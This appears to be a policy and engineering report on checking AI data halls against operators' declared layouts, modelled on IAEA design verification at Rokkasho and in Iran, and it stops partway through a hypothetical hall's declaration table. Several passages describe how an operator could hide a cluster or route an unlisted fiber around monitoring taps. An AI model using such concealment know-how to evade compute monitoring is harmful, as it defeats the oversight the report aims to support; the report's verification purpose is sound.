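# Checking AI data halls as built against their declared layouts

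## What an AI data hall contains and why its layout matters

An AI data hall is one or more rooms in a data center that hold racks of computers for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its layout consists of the rooms, electrical circuits, cooling pipes and network cables, and the positions of the machines they serve. Layout verification means comparing the hall as built with the layout its operator has declared. Nuclear inspectors have made such comparisons at reactors and fuel plants for decades, but no similar regime appears to operate for AI data halls. States have begun to consider international agreements on AI, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether the parties can check each other's compliance.

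The operator runs the facility and formally declares its layout, equipment and connections. The inspector examines whether that declaration is true. Papers on AI verification often call the operator the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier", and in the hardest case they assume that the operator has its own government's support. Outsiders rarely get into these buildings. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which the company Digital Realty let a reporter photograph its innovation lab and tour a campus under construction. The reporter concluded that companies can show how the facilities work without revealing proprietary information. However, a press tour is very different from an inspection because the host chooses the route.

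### From the grid to the chip

A rack is a steel cabinet, usually about 60 centimeters wide and a little over two meters tall, that holds a stack of servers. Each server contains several accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). The chip designer NVIDIA sells a machine that fills a rack and contains 72 GPUs. Operators connect accelerators into larger units called pods. Harack and colleagues describe a pod as dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on training a model or on inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

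Electricity reaches the site at high voltage, which a substation lowers. Medium-voltage cables carry the power to transformers near the hall, which reduce the voltage again to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through switchboards, whose breakers can cut off individual circuits, and usually through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that supplies the hall until backup generators start. It reaches the racks through a busway, a set of metal-clad conductors above a row of racks with connection points along its length, or through cables from a power panel on the floor. Many halls duplicate much of this chain so that a rack keeps running when one feed fails.

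Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Fans can cool lightly loaded racks, but in dense AI racks pumps push liquid through metal plates directly on the chips. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to chillers or dry coolers outside the hall. The *Data Center Design Guide* from AMD, another accelerator maker, treats power, cooling and networking as one design problem because denser computing needs all three at once, including networks that sustain a total of hundreds of terabits per second.

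A hall has several networks, and their differences matter for inspection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses NVIDIA's names for them. The compute fabric links accelerators to one another and carries tensors, the large arrays of numbers that chips exchange during a calculation. The storage fabric moves files such as saved copies of a model. The frontend network carries prompts, answers, file transfers and administrators' sessions. It is also the one that connects the hall to the outside world, through switches and routers that lead to where telecommunications companies' fibers enter the building. Traffic on the compute and storage fabrics is far heavier, but frontend traffic is easier to interpret because it includes the text that goes into and comes out of a model.

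All of these services pass through penetrations, the openings that builders make in walls, floors and ceilings for cables, pipes and ducts. A main cooling pipe or a bundle of power cables needs an easily visible hole, but a fiber-optic cable can pass through one a few millimeters across. A hidden cluster would not need many fibers, because inference requires very little bandwidth to the outside, as calculations by Scher and Thiergart, cited by Harack and colleagues, indicate. The cluster would therefore leave large traces in the power and cooling systems and perhaps a tiny one in the network.

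### What the drawings show

Engineers describe a hall with several kinds of drawing, and layout verification depends on three of them. A floor plan is a scaled view from above. Oracle's *Information for Design Review*, a checklist for sites that will house the company's equipment, lists typical contents: walls, columns, doors, rack locations, row identifiers, power panels or busways, branch circuits, and the load on each row. An inspector can take a floor plan into the building and check whether each wall is where the drawing shows it, and whether the dimensions leave space for a room that the drawing omits.

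A single-line diagram shows the electrical system from the grid connection to the racks. Large installations use three-phase power, which travels on three live conductors, and the diagram draws each three-phase circuit as one line. Standard symbols mark the transformers, breakers, generators and switchboards, usually with their ratings. The diagram shows which equipment feeds which, and how much current each part can carry. It gives little information about where the equipment stands or the routes the cables take.

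A network topology lists which ports are connected to each other. One entry might connect port 3 of a server to port 17 of a switch. The topology can be drawn as a graph, with devices as points and links as lines. An inspector can use it to work out which routes data could take out of a pod and how many links they would have to watch. Like the single-line diagram, it doesn't show distance, so a link between neighboring racks can look identical to a link to another building.

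The drawings can be checked against one another. Every rack on the floor plan should have a feed on the single-line diagram, and its servers should have ports in the network topology. A large circuit that ends at no rack needs an explanation, as do forty cables running to a switch in a row where the floor plan shows only ten servers. These comparisons take little effort and no site visit, but they cannot reveal a room that the operator has left out of all three drawings. Finding one requires a site visit.

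Operators already share such drawings with commercial partners, as the Oracle checklist illustrates, so declaring a layout would not be entirely new to them. But a partner reviews the design to confirm that its equipment will fit and run, and has little reason to suspect a false wall. The drawings may also be wrong for innocent reasons. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, observes that construction of AI data centers now begins with partly completed design documents, because chip, power and cooling manufacturers keep issuing new technical information. The finished work also gets little independent checking. According to the trade journal Quality Magazine, the contractors and the owner typically verify the installation documents, but often only the contractors review the quality of the installation itself. An inspector who arrived with the original drawings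 should expect many discrepancies, most of them innocent.

### Why anyone would want the layout checked

These difficulties are worth accepting because of what an inspector would have to establish under an agreement on AI. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, the inspector must confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and must also rule out undeclared uses. Large-scale here means thousands of AI chips working for several months.

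A declared use might break the rules openly, in the hope that nobody notices, or the operator might misdescribe it. An undeclared use might run on machines the inspector knows about or on concealed ones. Concealed machines might stand alone at a secret site or sit inside an otherwise declared data center. A layout check most directly addresses this last case. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will choose whichever route offers the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Even flawless monitoring of every declared chip would achieve little if the operator could run a second cluster hidden in the same building.

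Such a cluster need not be large. At 72 accelerators to a rack, a cluster of 2,000, near the bottom of the range that counts as large-scale, fills 28 racks. If each rack takes up about 3 square meters, including its share of the aisle, the cluster needs roughly 84 square meters of floor, about a third of a tennis court. If each rack draws 120 kilowatts, the cluster needs about 3.4 megawatts, or a little over 1 percent of the load at a 300-megawatt site. The floor area and power per rack are illustrative assumptions, and the total leaves out pumps, chillers and electrical rooms, but the scale is about right. An inspector could easily miss the room when walking through the building but would easily find it by measuring. Small clusters may also matter more than their size suggests. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread the training of a large model over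 several sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a violator could divide the work among several such rooms.

The layout also matters for monitoring the machines that the operator does declare. Many monitoring proposals rely on devices outside the chips, and those devices work only if they are in the right places. Cankaya has designed one of the more detailed systems. Network taps copy the traffic on the frontend links and compute hashes of it, short codes that match only the original data. The inspector receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the facility. This environment re-runs the work and reports whether it was as claimed, without confidential data leaving the building.

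The design assumes that a monitored pod can communicate only across a tapped frontend link. One unlisted fiber defeats that assumption, however good the taps are, because traffic on the fiber produces no hashes to challenge. Cankaya states that physical security is a prerequisite, and that access controls, guarding and inspection must ensure that devices are "wired and installed correctly".

The paper groups its expectations for physical security by how often someone must check them. Continuous monitoring covers the outer perimeter, the people who enter and leave, the devices those people touch, suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers, and the cabling of the taps and sensors. Occasional inspection of random samples covers the optical parts that control which way data flows, the behavior of the sensors, the origin of the devices, and any anti-tamper seals. Some things remain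 untrusted even after inspection, chiefly processors that the relying party's own country did not make and software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify. Almost everything on the continuous list depends on a verified layout, since guards, for example, can log who comes and goes only if they know where all the doors are.

Yet the paper assumes the system is already live and leaves the specification for secure setup "out of scope". It mentions attacks on the construction process as a danger, and its open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them. A layout check would fill much of that gap by establishing how the rooms, circuits and links were arranged when monitoring began.

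Harack and colleagues rely on the same foundation for what they call a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. In all four versions, they assume that inspectors have already extensively verified the hardware inside and that nobody can bring in more. They also explain that negative claims are generally hard to prove, because an operator can show one system in full and still keep a secret parallel one. Their answer is that data systems are physical, so an operator can in principle show that a building has no other way to communicate. Doing so would largely involve checking the building's layout.

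A correct layout shows which machines could exchange data and what power and cooling they could use, but not what they compute.

This limit helps explain why Baker and colleagues list design information verification, the nuclear agency's term for on-site checks against a declared design, among 15 "merely supplemental" mechanisms. Each mechanism on that list either cannot fully meet any of their goals or is clearly open to circumvention. The label seems fair for layout checks alone, since an operator who passed one could still misuse declared machines or build a secret site elsewhere. But the main mechanisms depend on layout more than the label suggests, because an inspector can rely on taps and power sensors for complete readings only after confirming that no cable or circuit bypasses them.

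### How far published proposals go

Those supplemental mechanisms include the closest published precedent for checking data halls against their declared layouts, a three-sentence passage by Baker and colleagues. They explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, verifies facility designs, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure that a plant has no hidden rooms or piping. They add that similar checks could help ensure that AI data centers have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters, but they give no procedure.

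A fuller treatment might have come from *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec judges these counterparts on technical, institutional, political and temporal feasibility, and discusses three at length. A shared database of open-source information about AI rates "high", because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI developers rates "medium". A confidential report of all the hardware in a data center, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment, rates "low". It is the counterpart to the IAEA's physical inventory listing, an itemized account of the nuclear material at a facility.

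The low rating has more to do with institutions than with engineering. Krawec objects that hardware reports would need a central body with the power to demand them, and none exists. Two rival states might manage without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when their national institutions verified each other's nuclear arms. But even a perfect inventory would cover only the equipment the operator chose to list, and it would not show whether the building had space and power for more. The paper's main text never mentions design information. It refers readers to an appendix for the complete set of 24 tools, but the version in the conference proceedings lacks that appendix, so it is unclear whether the mapping covers facility design.

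Harack and colleagues write that operators can use well-established methods to prove that buildings follow their design specifications and that hardware connections match expectations, but they do not spell out these methods. They expect intensive inspections at first, then return visits when the operator changes equipment, when the inspector issues a challenge, or at random. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data center's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible within two years, and considers existing fences and cameras likely to suffice if both sides can watch them. This monitoring cannot start without a complete list of entrances. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025) proposes combining cryptographic evidence from the machines with tamper-evident cameras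 and access logs, so that outside auditors can confirm how a data center is configured and what it is running.

Nobody appears to have published a full scheme for checking data halls, one that specifies what the operator declares, how inspectors measure the building and trace its circuits and links, how much they must examine, and what happens after a change. Technology does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, classes physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. That rating covers inspection in general. Inspectors also need a declaration precise enough to check walls and cables against, which is harder to provide than access to the building.

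## How the IAEA checks a nuclear facility against its declared design

Operators declare a facility's design to the IAEA by completing a standard form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ). Inspectors first read the answers for gaps and contradictions, a step the agency calls design information examination (DIE). They then check the facility on site, which is called design information verification (DIV). They repeat this check at intervals for as long as the facility exists, and when the operator reports a relevant change.

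The legal basis for these checks is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the template for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 42 requires a state to supply design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility, but leaves the deadline to a supplementary document. Paragraphs 43 and 44 list what the information must cover, from the general layout of important equipment to the safety rules that inspectors must follow. Paragraph 45 requires the state to report relevant modifications far enough ahead for inspectors to adjust their procedures. Paragraph 46 lists the agency's purposes in examining the information, and paragraph 47 provides for re-examination when conditions or technology change. Paragraph 48 allows the agency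 to send inspectors to check the information on site.

The purposes listed in paragraph 46 include dividing the plant into areas where inspectors can balance incoming material against outgoing material, choosing where to measure it, and deciding where to put seals and cameras. Ruling out hidden rooms is not among the listed purposes, but it still matters because an undeclared pipe could carry plutonium around a measuring point, much as an undeclared fiber could carry data around a network tap.

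### What the form covers

The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, has 39 questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects the form from American operators and estimates that each response takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks for one person. The questions run in this order:

- Questions 1 to 12 cover the facility's identity, owner, purpose, status and construction dates. The operator attaches drawings of the layout, including structural containment, fences, access, storage areas and the routes that nuclear material follows. Maps show the perimeter, other buildings, roads, railways and rivers.
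- Questions 13 to 17 cover the process, with flow diagrams of the main equipment and figures for design capacity and expected yearly throughput.
- Questions 18 to 25 follow the nuclear material through the plant: its form, quantities, waste streams, recycling loops and storage places.
- Questions 26 to 32 cover containers, transfer equipment, shielding, maintenance, physical protection and safety rules for inspectors.
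- Questions 33 to 36 cover bookkeeping and measurement. The operator completes a separate sheet, with 19 entries, for each point where it measures or samples material.
- Questions 37 to 39 cover decommissioning and anything else the operator considers relevant.

A responsible officer signs the form, which inspectors also use as a checklist. The front page has boxes for the dates of the initial data, the verification and the latest review. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for research and power reactors is longer, at 59 questions, but has the same estimate of 360 hours. It opens with the same questions, and later ones cover fuel assemblies, the coolant circuit, and the reactor vessel and its openings.

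Only two of the 39 questions on the form for reprocessing plants, numbers 10 and 11, are mainly about buildings and grounds. Neither requires a list of penetrations or a statement that the drawings show every room. Far more of the form covers the nuclear material and how the operator measures it, so the value of the layout declaration depends heavily on the attached drawings.

### From the desk to the site

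In the desk examination, inspectors look for missing or inconsistent answers and decide which parts of the plant need checking. Under INFCIRC/153, a state doesn't have to send especially sensitive design information to IAEA headquarters in Vienna if inspectors can study it on the state's premises and consult it again later. For less sensitive material, the agency has an online portal that accepts completed DIQs. By June 2025, 127 states had joined it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

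During construction, inspectors can see pipes and openings that concrete or heavy shielding will later hide. In 2024 and 2025, the IAEA was inspecting the main process building of a fuel fabrication plant under construction in Japan, which the state expected to finish in March 2028. It was also checking the underground spent fuel repository that Finland is excavating, and the plant that will seal the fuel into canisters. Once a facility is running, inspectors check it for changes from the design they verified earlier.

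The visits continue for decades. At Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, the agency combines design verification with a regular quarterly inspection. On its visit of 1 to 3 June 2026, it also examined newly updated design information questionnaires (DIQs) for all three units.

The agency carried out 676 DIVs between July 2021 and June 2022, nearly two a day. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out over 3,000 field activities of all kinds, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. If the number of DIVs has stayed about the same, they make up roughly a fifth of the field work and average about one visit per location every two years. The frequency varies widely, as Bushehr is due four visits a year and many small laboratories need far fewer.

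### Why the deadline moved to the decision to build

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the problems caused by late declarations back to 1969, when IAEA inspectors first visited a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State. The plant was already running, so the operator had no chance to submit a DIQ beforehand. The inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and wrote down the readings for themselves.

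The IAEA did receive DIQs for later plants, but under a rule that gave inspectors little time. The rule, Code 3.1 of the supplementary document mentioned in paragraph 42, originally set the deadline at 180 days before a facility was due to first receive nuclear material. By then builders had normally finished the plant and were probably testing it. At Tokai, a Japanese reprocessing plant that opened in 1978, the IAEA had almost no influence on the early design. Inspectors later tried to add their own equipment, and much of it proved inadequate or unusable. A program of improvements began in 1987 and took about ten years. Ehinger and Johnson describe installing data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible.

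Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq carried out secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities but did not search neighboring buildings. The IAEA's board tightened the rules in 1992. Under one of the changes, modified Code 3.1, a state must submit initial design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorize construction, whichever comes first. It then sends fuller information during preliminary design, construction and commissioning.

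The change gives inspectors years of warning and lets them see inside a building before its walls are closed up. It doesn't require the operator to make the design easy to inspect. Engineers who practise "safeguards by design" aim to do that by considering inspectors' needs from the start. Whitlock (2024) describes this as a voluntary practice that neither replaces the duty to report early nor adds requirements.

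### Rokkasho: what inspectors could and could not check

The IAEA faced its largest test at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, for which it began preparing in 1987. The plant has a design throughput of 800 tonnes of heavy metal (the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel) a year, eight times that of Tokai. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so at full capacity the plant would separate about 8 tonnes a year. Even if inspectors could measure this flow to within 1 percent, for example, they would be uncertain about 80 kilograms a year, ten times the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one weapon. Ehinger and Johnson write that the people involved always knew that measurements at a plant this large could not reliably detect the loss of a weapon's worth of material. Inspectors therefore needed other evidence that the operator had built and was running the plant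 as declared.

The operator of the Rokkasho plant, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), supplied preliminary design information very early. This let inspectors visit the site and plan their staffing. It was less useful than it could have been, because JNFL's contracts made the design hard to change and the IAEA could not specify its requirements until it had settled its own approach. Five people led the IAEA's Rokkasho project in succession between 1991 and 2006, and the team had about 35 members in the final stage.

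Some design documents were too sensitive to send to Vienna, either for commercial reasons or because they could help someone make weapons material. They stayed in a controlled area of the plant under an IAEA seal and a Japanese state seal. Inspectors could often verify the sensitive features indirectly, by observing tests or by checking the equipment around them.

IAEA inspectors could not check even all the features that mattered for safeguards, so the agency ranked those features by importance. Inspectors examined all of the most important ones and only a small random sample of the least important.

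JNFL's control system would monitor hundreds of tanks, and after reviewing the design the IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 relevant to safeguards. To calibrate a tank, workers add measured amounts of liquid and record how the instruments respond. For the less important tanks, the IAEA took JNFL's readings and calculated its own calibration equations from them. For more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one complete run and recorded the data independently. For the most important, they fully inspected three runs. The work was slow and labor-intensive, and much of it happened inside concrete cells that would later be permanently closed, so future calibrations will have to use lines that run in from accessible corridors, which are not always the ones the original tests used.

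The tank that receives dissolved fuel mattered most, because a reprocessing plant makes its first highly accurate measurement of the incoming material there. JNFL built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how the tank would behave. The instruments blow air through narrow dip tubes into the liquid and measure the pressure, which depends on the liquid's depth and density. After installation, tests without nuclear material revealed a serious flaw in the sheaths that held the tubes steady during mixing. Air bubbles collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings. JNFL cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which took considerable money and time.

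A comparison with drawings would have missed this fault if the drawings also showed the sheaths. People found it by filling the tank and looking at the measurements. An accurate drawing can still give a wrong idea of how equipment behaves, so an inspector in a data hall has the same reason to ask for working tests, such as switching off a circuit to see which racks lose power.

The inspectors' other large problem was making sure that what they had verified stayed the same. This is called continuity of knowledge, which means having unbroken evidence, from seals, cameras or repeated checks, that nothing has changed since the last verification. Inspectors traced and documented the critical pipe runs. They also returned to randomly chosen cells just before builders closed them permanently, to make sure that nobody had altered the contents since the first check. The European Commission's research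 center at Ispra in Italy developed a three-dimensional laser scanner for the project, which recorded verified areas for later comparison.

These efforts did not always succeed, and Ehinger and Johnson don't say how often they failed or in which cells. Some of the pipes remain accessible in theory, but rechecking them would be very difficult. At the time of their paper, nobody had adapted the scanner for areas that had since become radioactive. A second paper, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), calls continuity of knowledge the biggest challenge of the design work.

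The instruments were expensive too. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, and inspectors take a long time to review the images even with better software. To save money and space, the IAEA shared many instruments with the state or the operator. But most of the shared instruments had few features for proving that their data were genuine, and adding such features later raised the cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that each party should have its own instruments where possible. They also rank the observations of knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors inside the plant above any equipment.

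### Iran: access and technique

Japan wanted the checks at Rokkasho to succeed and paid for a large part of the work, and the published accounts describe no attempt to hide anything. The Iranian cases were a much harder test of the method.

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the original version. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, which turned out to be in tunnels at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of having built the plant in secret. Iran argued that its letter was early, because the original code required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that a state cannot drop the modified code on its own, so Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Iran dated that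 decision to 2007, although satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004.

When inspectors visited in late October 2009, Iran let them into all areas of the plant, and they found that it matched the design information, so the visit succeeded as a DIV. But most of the construction was already done by then, and the agency could not learn from the visit whether Iran was building another plant elsewhere.

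Fordow later provided a rare public example of inspectors catching an undeclared change. An enrichment plant uses pipes to link its centrifuges into groups called cascades. During an unannounced inspection in January 2023, IAEA inspectors saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. They already knew about the centrifuges, but the piping between them had changed. The closest equivalent in a data hall would be a new cable between two declared pods. Inspectors have a fair chance of noticing that kind of change if they have a current, detailed declaration and the right to arrive without warning.

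Iran resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped again on 23 February 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the code, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran has publicly announced plans for several new reactors, but the agency has received no early design information for any of them. The board of the IAEA (2026) stressed in a resolution that the code is a legal obligation and that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

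The IAEA has never checked the design of one Iranian enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites that day and the agency cancelled the visit. In February 2026 the agency asked again and offered to start with the desk examination, either at the plant or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. Iran replied that the plant had come under attack. Nine months later inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and Iran had not let them see the design plans, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

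Elsewhere in the country, design verification partly resumed and then largely stopped. The head of the IAEA (2025) told the board in November 2025 that inspectors had done inspections and DIVs at many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency suspended its work. It returned to Bushehr in June, but reported that month that it had had no access to any of the other 19 declared facilities during the period covered. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) describes a further inspection at Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. Iran says that talks on resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks, and that it will fully resume its safeguards obligations when legal and practical conditions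 allow.

Satellite images have provided a little of the information that inspectors could not collect on site. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not show how the tunnels were arranged. The IAEA asked to carry out design information verification (DIV) there but was not able to.

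Almost all of these are failures of access. The agency learned of Fordow years late, has never seen the new Isfahan plant, and cannot return to the sites that were bombed. Better scanners or drawings would not have changed any of that. Inspectors were able to compare a declared design with the real plant in two cases at Fordow, and the comparison worked both times. The recorded failures of technique, such as the gaps in continuity of knowledge at Rokkasho, are smaller.

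The public record does not show how often inspectors carrying out DIV miss something once they are inside, because if an operator had successfully hidden a room from them, there would be no report of it. One clear detection at Fordow is too little to estimate a miss rate from.

### What carries over to data halls

The IAEA's timing rule is the easiest to apply to AI data halls. An agreement could require a declaration as soon as a company decides to build, so that inspectors could visit before builders close the walls, floors and ceilings. The first submission can be preliminary, so the design need not be complete. Halls that are already running present the problem the IAEA had at West Valley. Their operators can supply drawings, but no inspector watched the construction.

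Several practices from Rokkasho would also work in data halls with little change. Inspectors could check all of the most important features and a random sample of the rest. They could keep sensitive drawings on site under two seals, and attend the tests that contractors run before handing over a hall. They would need training, and the IAEA's introductory course for new inspectors lasts six months. A data-hall inspectorate would want former electricians or network engineers, who are more likely to notice that a cable tray is too full or a breaker too large.

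Data halls are easier to re-inspect than Rokkasho, where the hardest problem came from cells that nobody could safely enter once the plant started up. Inspectors can return to almost any space in a data hall, open a panel and look. But the operator can also get into those spaces to make changes. Rerouting a pipe inside a radioactive cell is a major engineering job, whereas two technicians can run a new fiber in an afternoon. A verified layout would therefore go out of date much faster than the design of a reprocessing plant.

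Critics of the nuclear comparison usually begin by arguing, with good reason, that nuclear material leaves traces and computer chips leave nothing comparable. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and work with them tends to leave particles behind. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, which can detect activities that a state never declared. If an operator removed a hidden cluster of chips the week before an inspection, the most suspicious thing left in the room might be an oversized power supply. Nuclear inspectors also use the layout together with an independent measurement of the material, so an error in one may show up in the other. Inspectors can count chips, but the count covers only those they can find.

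The critics' point is weaker for the largest nuclear plants, because inspectors at Rokkasho could not rely on measurement alone either. They compensated with tests, cameras, process monitoring and frequent visits. In a data hall, a working cluster's power use and heat would partly serve the same purpose. But both disappear when the machines are switched off, and inspectors would have to interpret them without the decades of experience that the IAEA has with radiation.

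A related objection is that nuclear DIV mainly supports the measurement of material, which is why so little of the questionnaire deals with buildings. In a data hall, inspectors would have to rely more on the layout check alone, including to rule out rooms and links that would be of minor interest in many nuclear facilities. The IAEA's long experience is good evidence that states will accept such inspections and that inspectors can organize them, but much weaker evidence that the inspections would find a small hidden cluster.

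Inspectors would also have less time to prepare for a data hall. The IAEA spent nearly two decades preparing for one plant at Rokkasho, while companies can build a data center in a year or two and refit it soon afterward. Much of the delay at Rokkasho came from inventing an approach for a plant unlike any before it. Data halls resemble one another more closely, so later inspections should go faster than the first.

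Creating the institutions that AI lacks would not guarantee inspectors access. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, but Iran refused inspectors access to the Isfahan plant despite its binding agreement. The agreement did allow the agency to tell other governments that it had not verified the plant, without having to prove that Iran was doing anything wrong there. An AI agreement could achieve the same only if its members had decided beforehand how they would respond to a refusal.

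Declared designs can also be useful to an enemy. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. A state might well worry that a full set of drawings for its largest data center would show an attacker which substation or cooling plant to hit. Storing the drawings on site would reduce the risk of a leak from the inspectors' headquarters, but the inspectors would still have seen them.

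The questionnaire would need the most rewriting, because a data hall's declaration would center on lists of penetrations, electrical circuits and network links, which the IAEA does not request in its version.

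## What the operator of a data hall would declare

Nobody appears to have issued a design questionnaire for data halls, but governments already collect declarations that cover parts of what one would include. The most detailed is a US checklist for secure rooms. Data-center operators also report to a European energy database, and some have had to describe their sites to a US export-control program, but both require much less physical detail.

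### Existing declarations

American officials handle some kinds of intelligence only in specially built rooms, which must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) includes the 21-page form for declaring such a room, the Fixed Facility Checklist. The applicant marks whether the form describes a room before construction, a room ready for final approval, or a later change. The attachments include a floor plan of the perimeter and a plan showing every ventilation duct that passes through it, with the duct's size. The applicant also describes the walls, gives the material and thickness of the true floor and ceiling, and states how far these are from any raised floor or false ceiling. An inspector could check several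 of these answers with a tape measure.

A seven-page companion form covers TEMPEST, the US government's name for protection against stray signals that could carry secrets out of a room. The form requires a plan of the lines, cables, pipes and ducts that leave the area. If a copper or coaxial line has no filter, the applicant must also state where it goes and what it connects to outside. Applicants whose lines are fiber-optic skip those questions, presumably because glass does not conduct stray electrical signals. A data-hall form would need to prioritize fiber instead, since it is the most likely connection for a hidden cluster.

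According to SAME (2024), a society of American military engineers, the site's security manager prepares the forms and floor plans, and several officials then approve different parts. They approve the room before any network inside it. The same order would suit a data hall, because network taps are of little use until someone has confirmed the room's boundaries.

One large weakness of the checklist as a model is that many of its answers are yes-or-no boxes. These work tolerably well when the owner and the approving official both want a secure room, because the owner might cut corners but has little reason to conceal a second room. A data-hall inspector could not assume that the operator has so little reason to hide one.

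The checklist's rules are still in force, but their timetable has changed. According to SIA (2026), a trade association for the security industry, the Director of National Intelligence required in January 2025 that all such rooms in the United States meet the directive by the end of 2028. The property company Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 removed a planning mechanism that many contractors had used to work toward that date. Version 1.5.1 of the specifications remains the baseline.

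The export-control precedent concerns AI data centers directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, opened an existing program to foreign data centers in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved site could then receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to state the address of each site, which chips they wanted and why, the computing power each use required, and their physical security arrangements. They also had to explain the network's architecture, name its service providers, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

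The list includes no floor plan or single-line diagram, and it sets no format for the explanation of the network. Unless BIS had used its power to request more, an official who arrived for a review would have had no drawing to compare with the building. BIS wanted to know where the chips were and who was using them. Some applicants had to show how they could verify that the chips were still in the right country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

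That program has probably ended. In January 2025 BIS amended it through the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips by country, but four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that the change removed the data-center program's framework from the regulations, but elsewhere it describes the deletion of only one of the program's caps.

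European reporting is much more routine. Any data center in the European Union whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report to a central database, according to *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Operators report every year. The industry association EUDCA lists 7 data points on the site and its operation, 18 indicators of energy use and sustainability, 2 figures for server and storage capacity, and 4 for data traffic. The site information includes the owner, the location and how far the operator has duplicated the power and cooling equipment. In April 2026 the European Commission was also consulting on a rating label based on the reports, according to Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026).

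These 31 names, categories and totals would not help anyone find a false wall. But a data-hall declaration with thousands of cable records would need something like the database's application programming interface. The European Commission specified this interface in addition to a user interface, so an operator's software can send records to the database directly.

### A hypothetical hall

A hypothetical hall makes it easier to judge how precise a declaration must be. Its operator declares the following figures, some of which are calculated by multiplying others.

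| Declared item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Internal length, width and height | 60 × 30 × 6 meters |
| Floor area | 1,800 square meters |
| Volume | 10,800 cubic meters |
| Accelerator racks | 64 |
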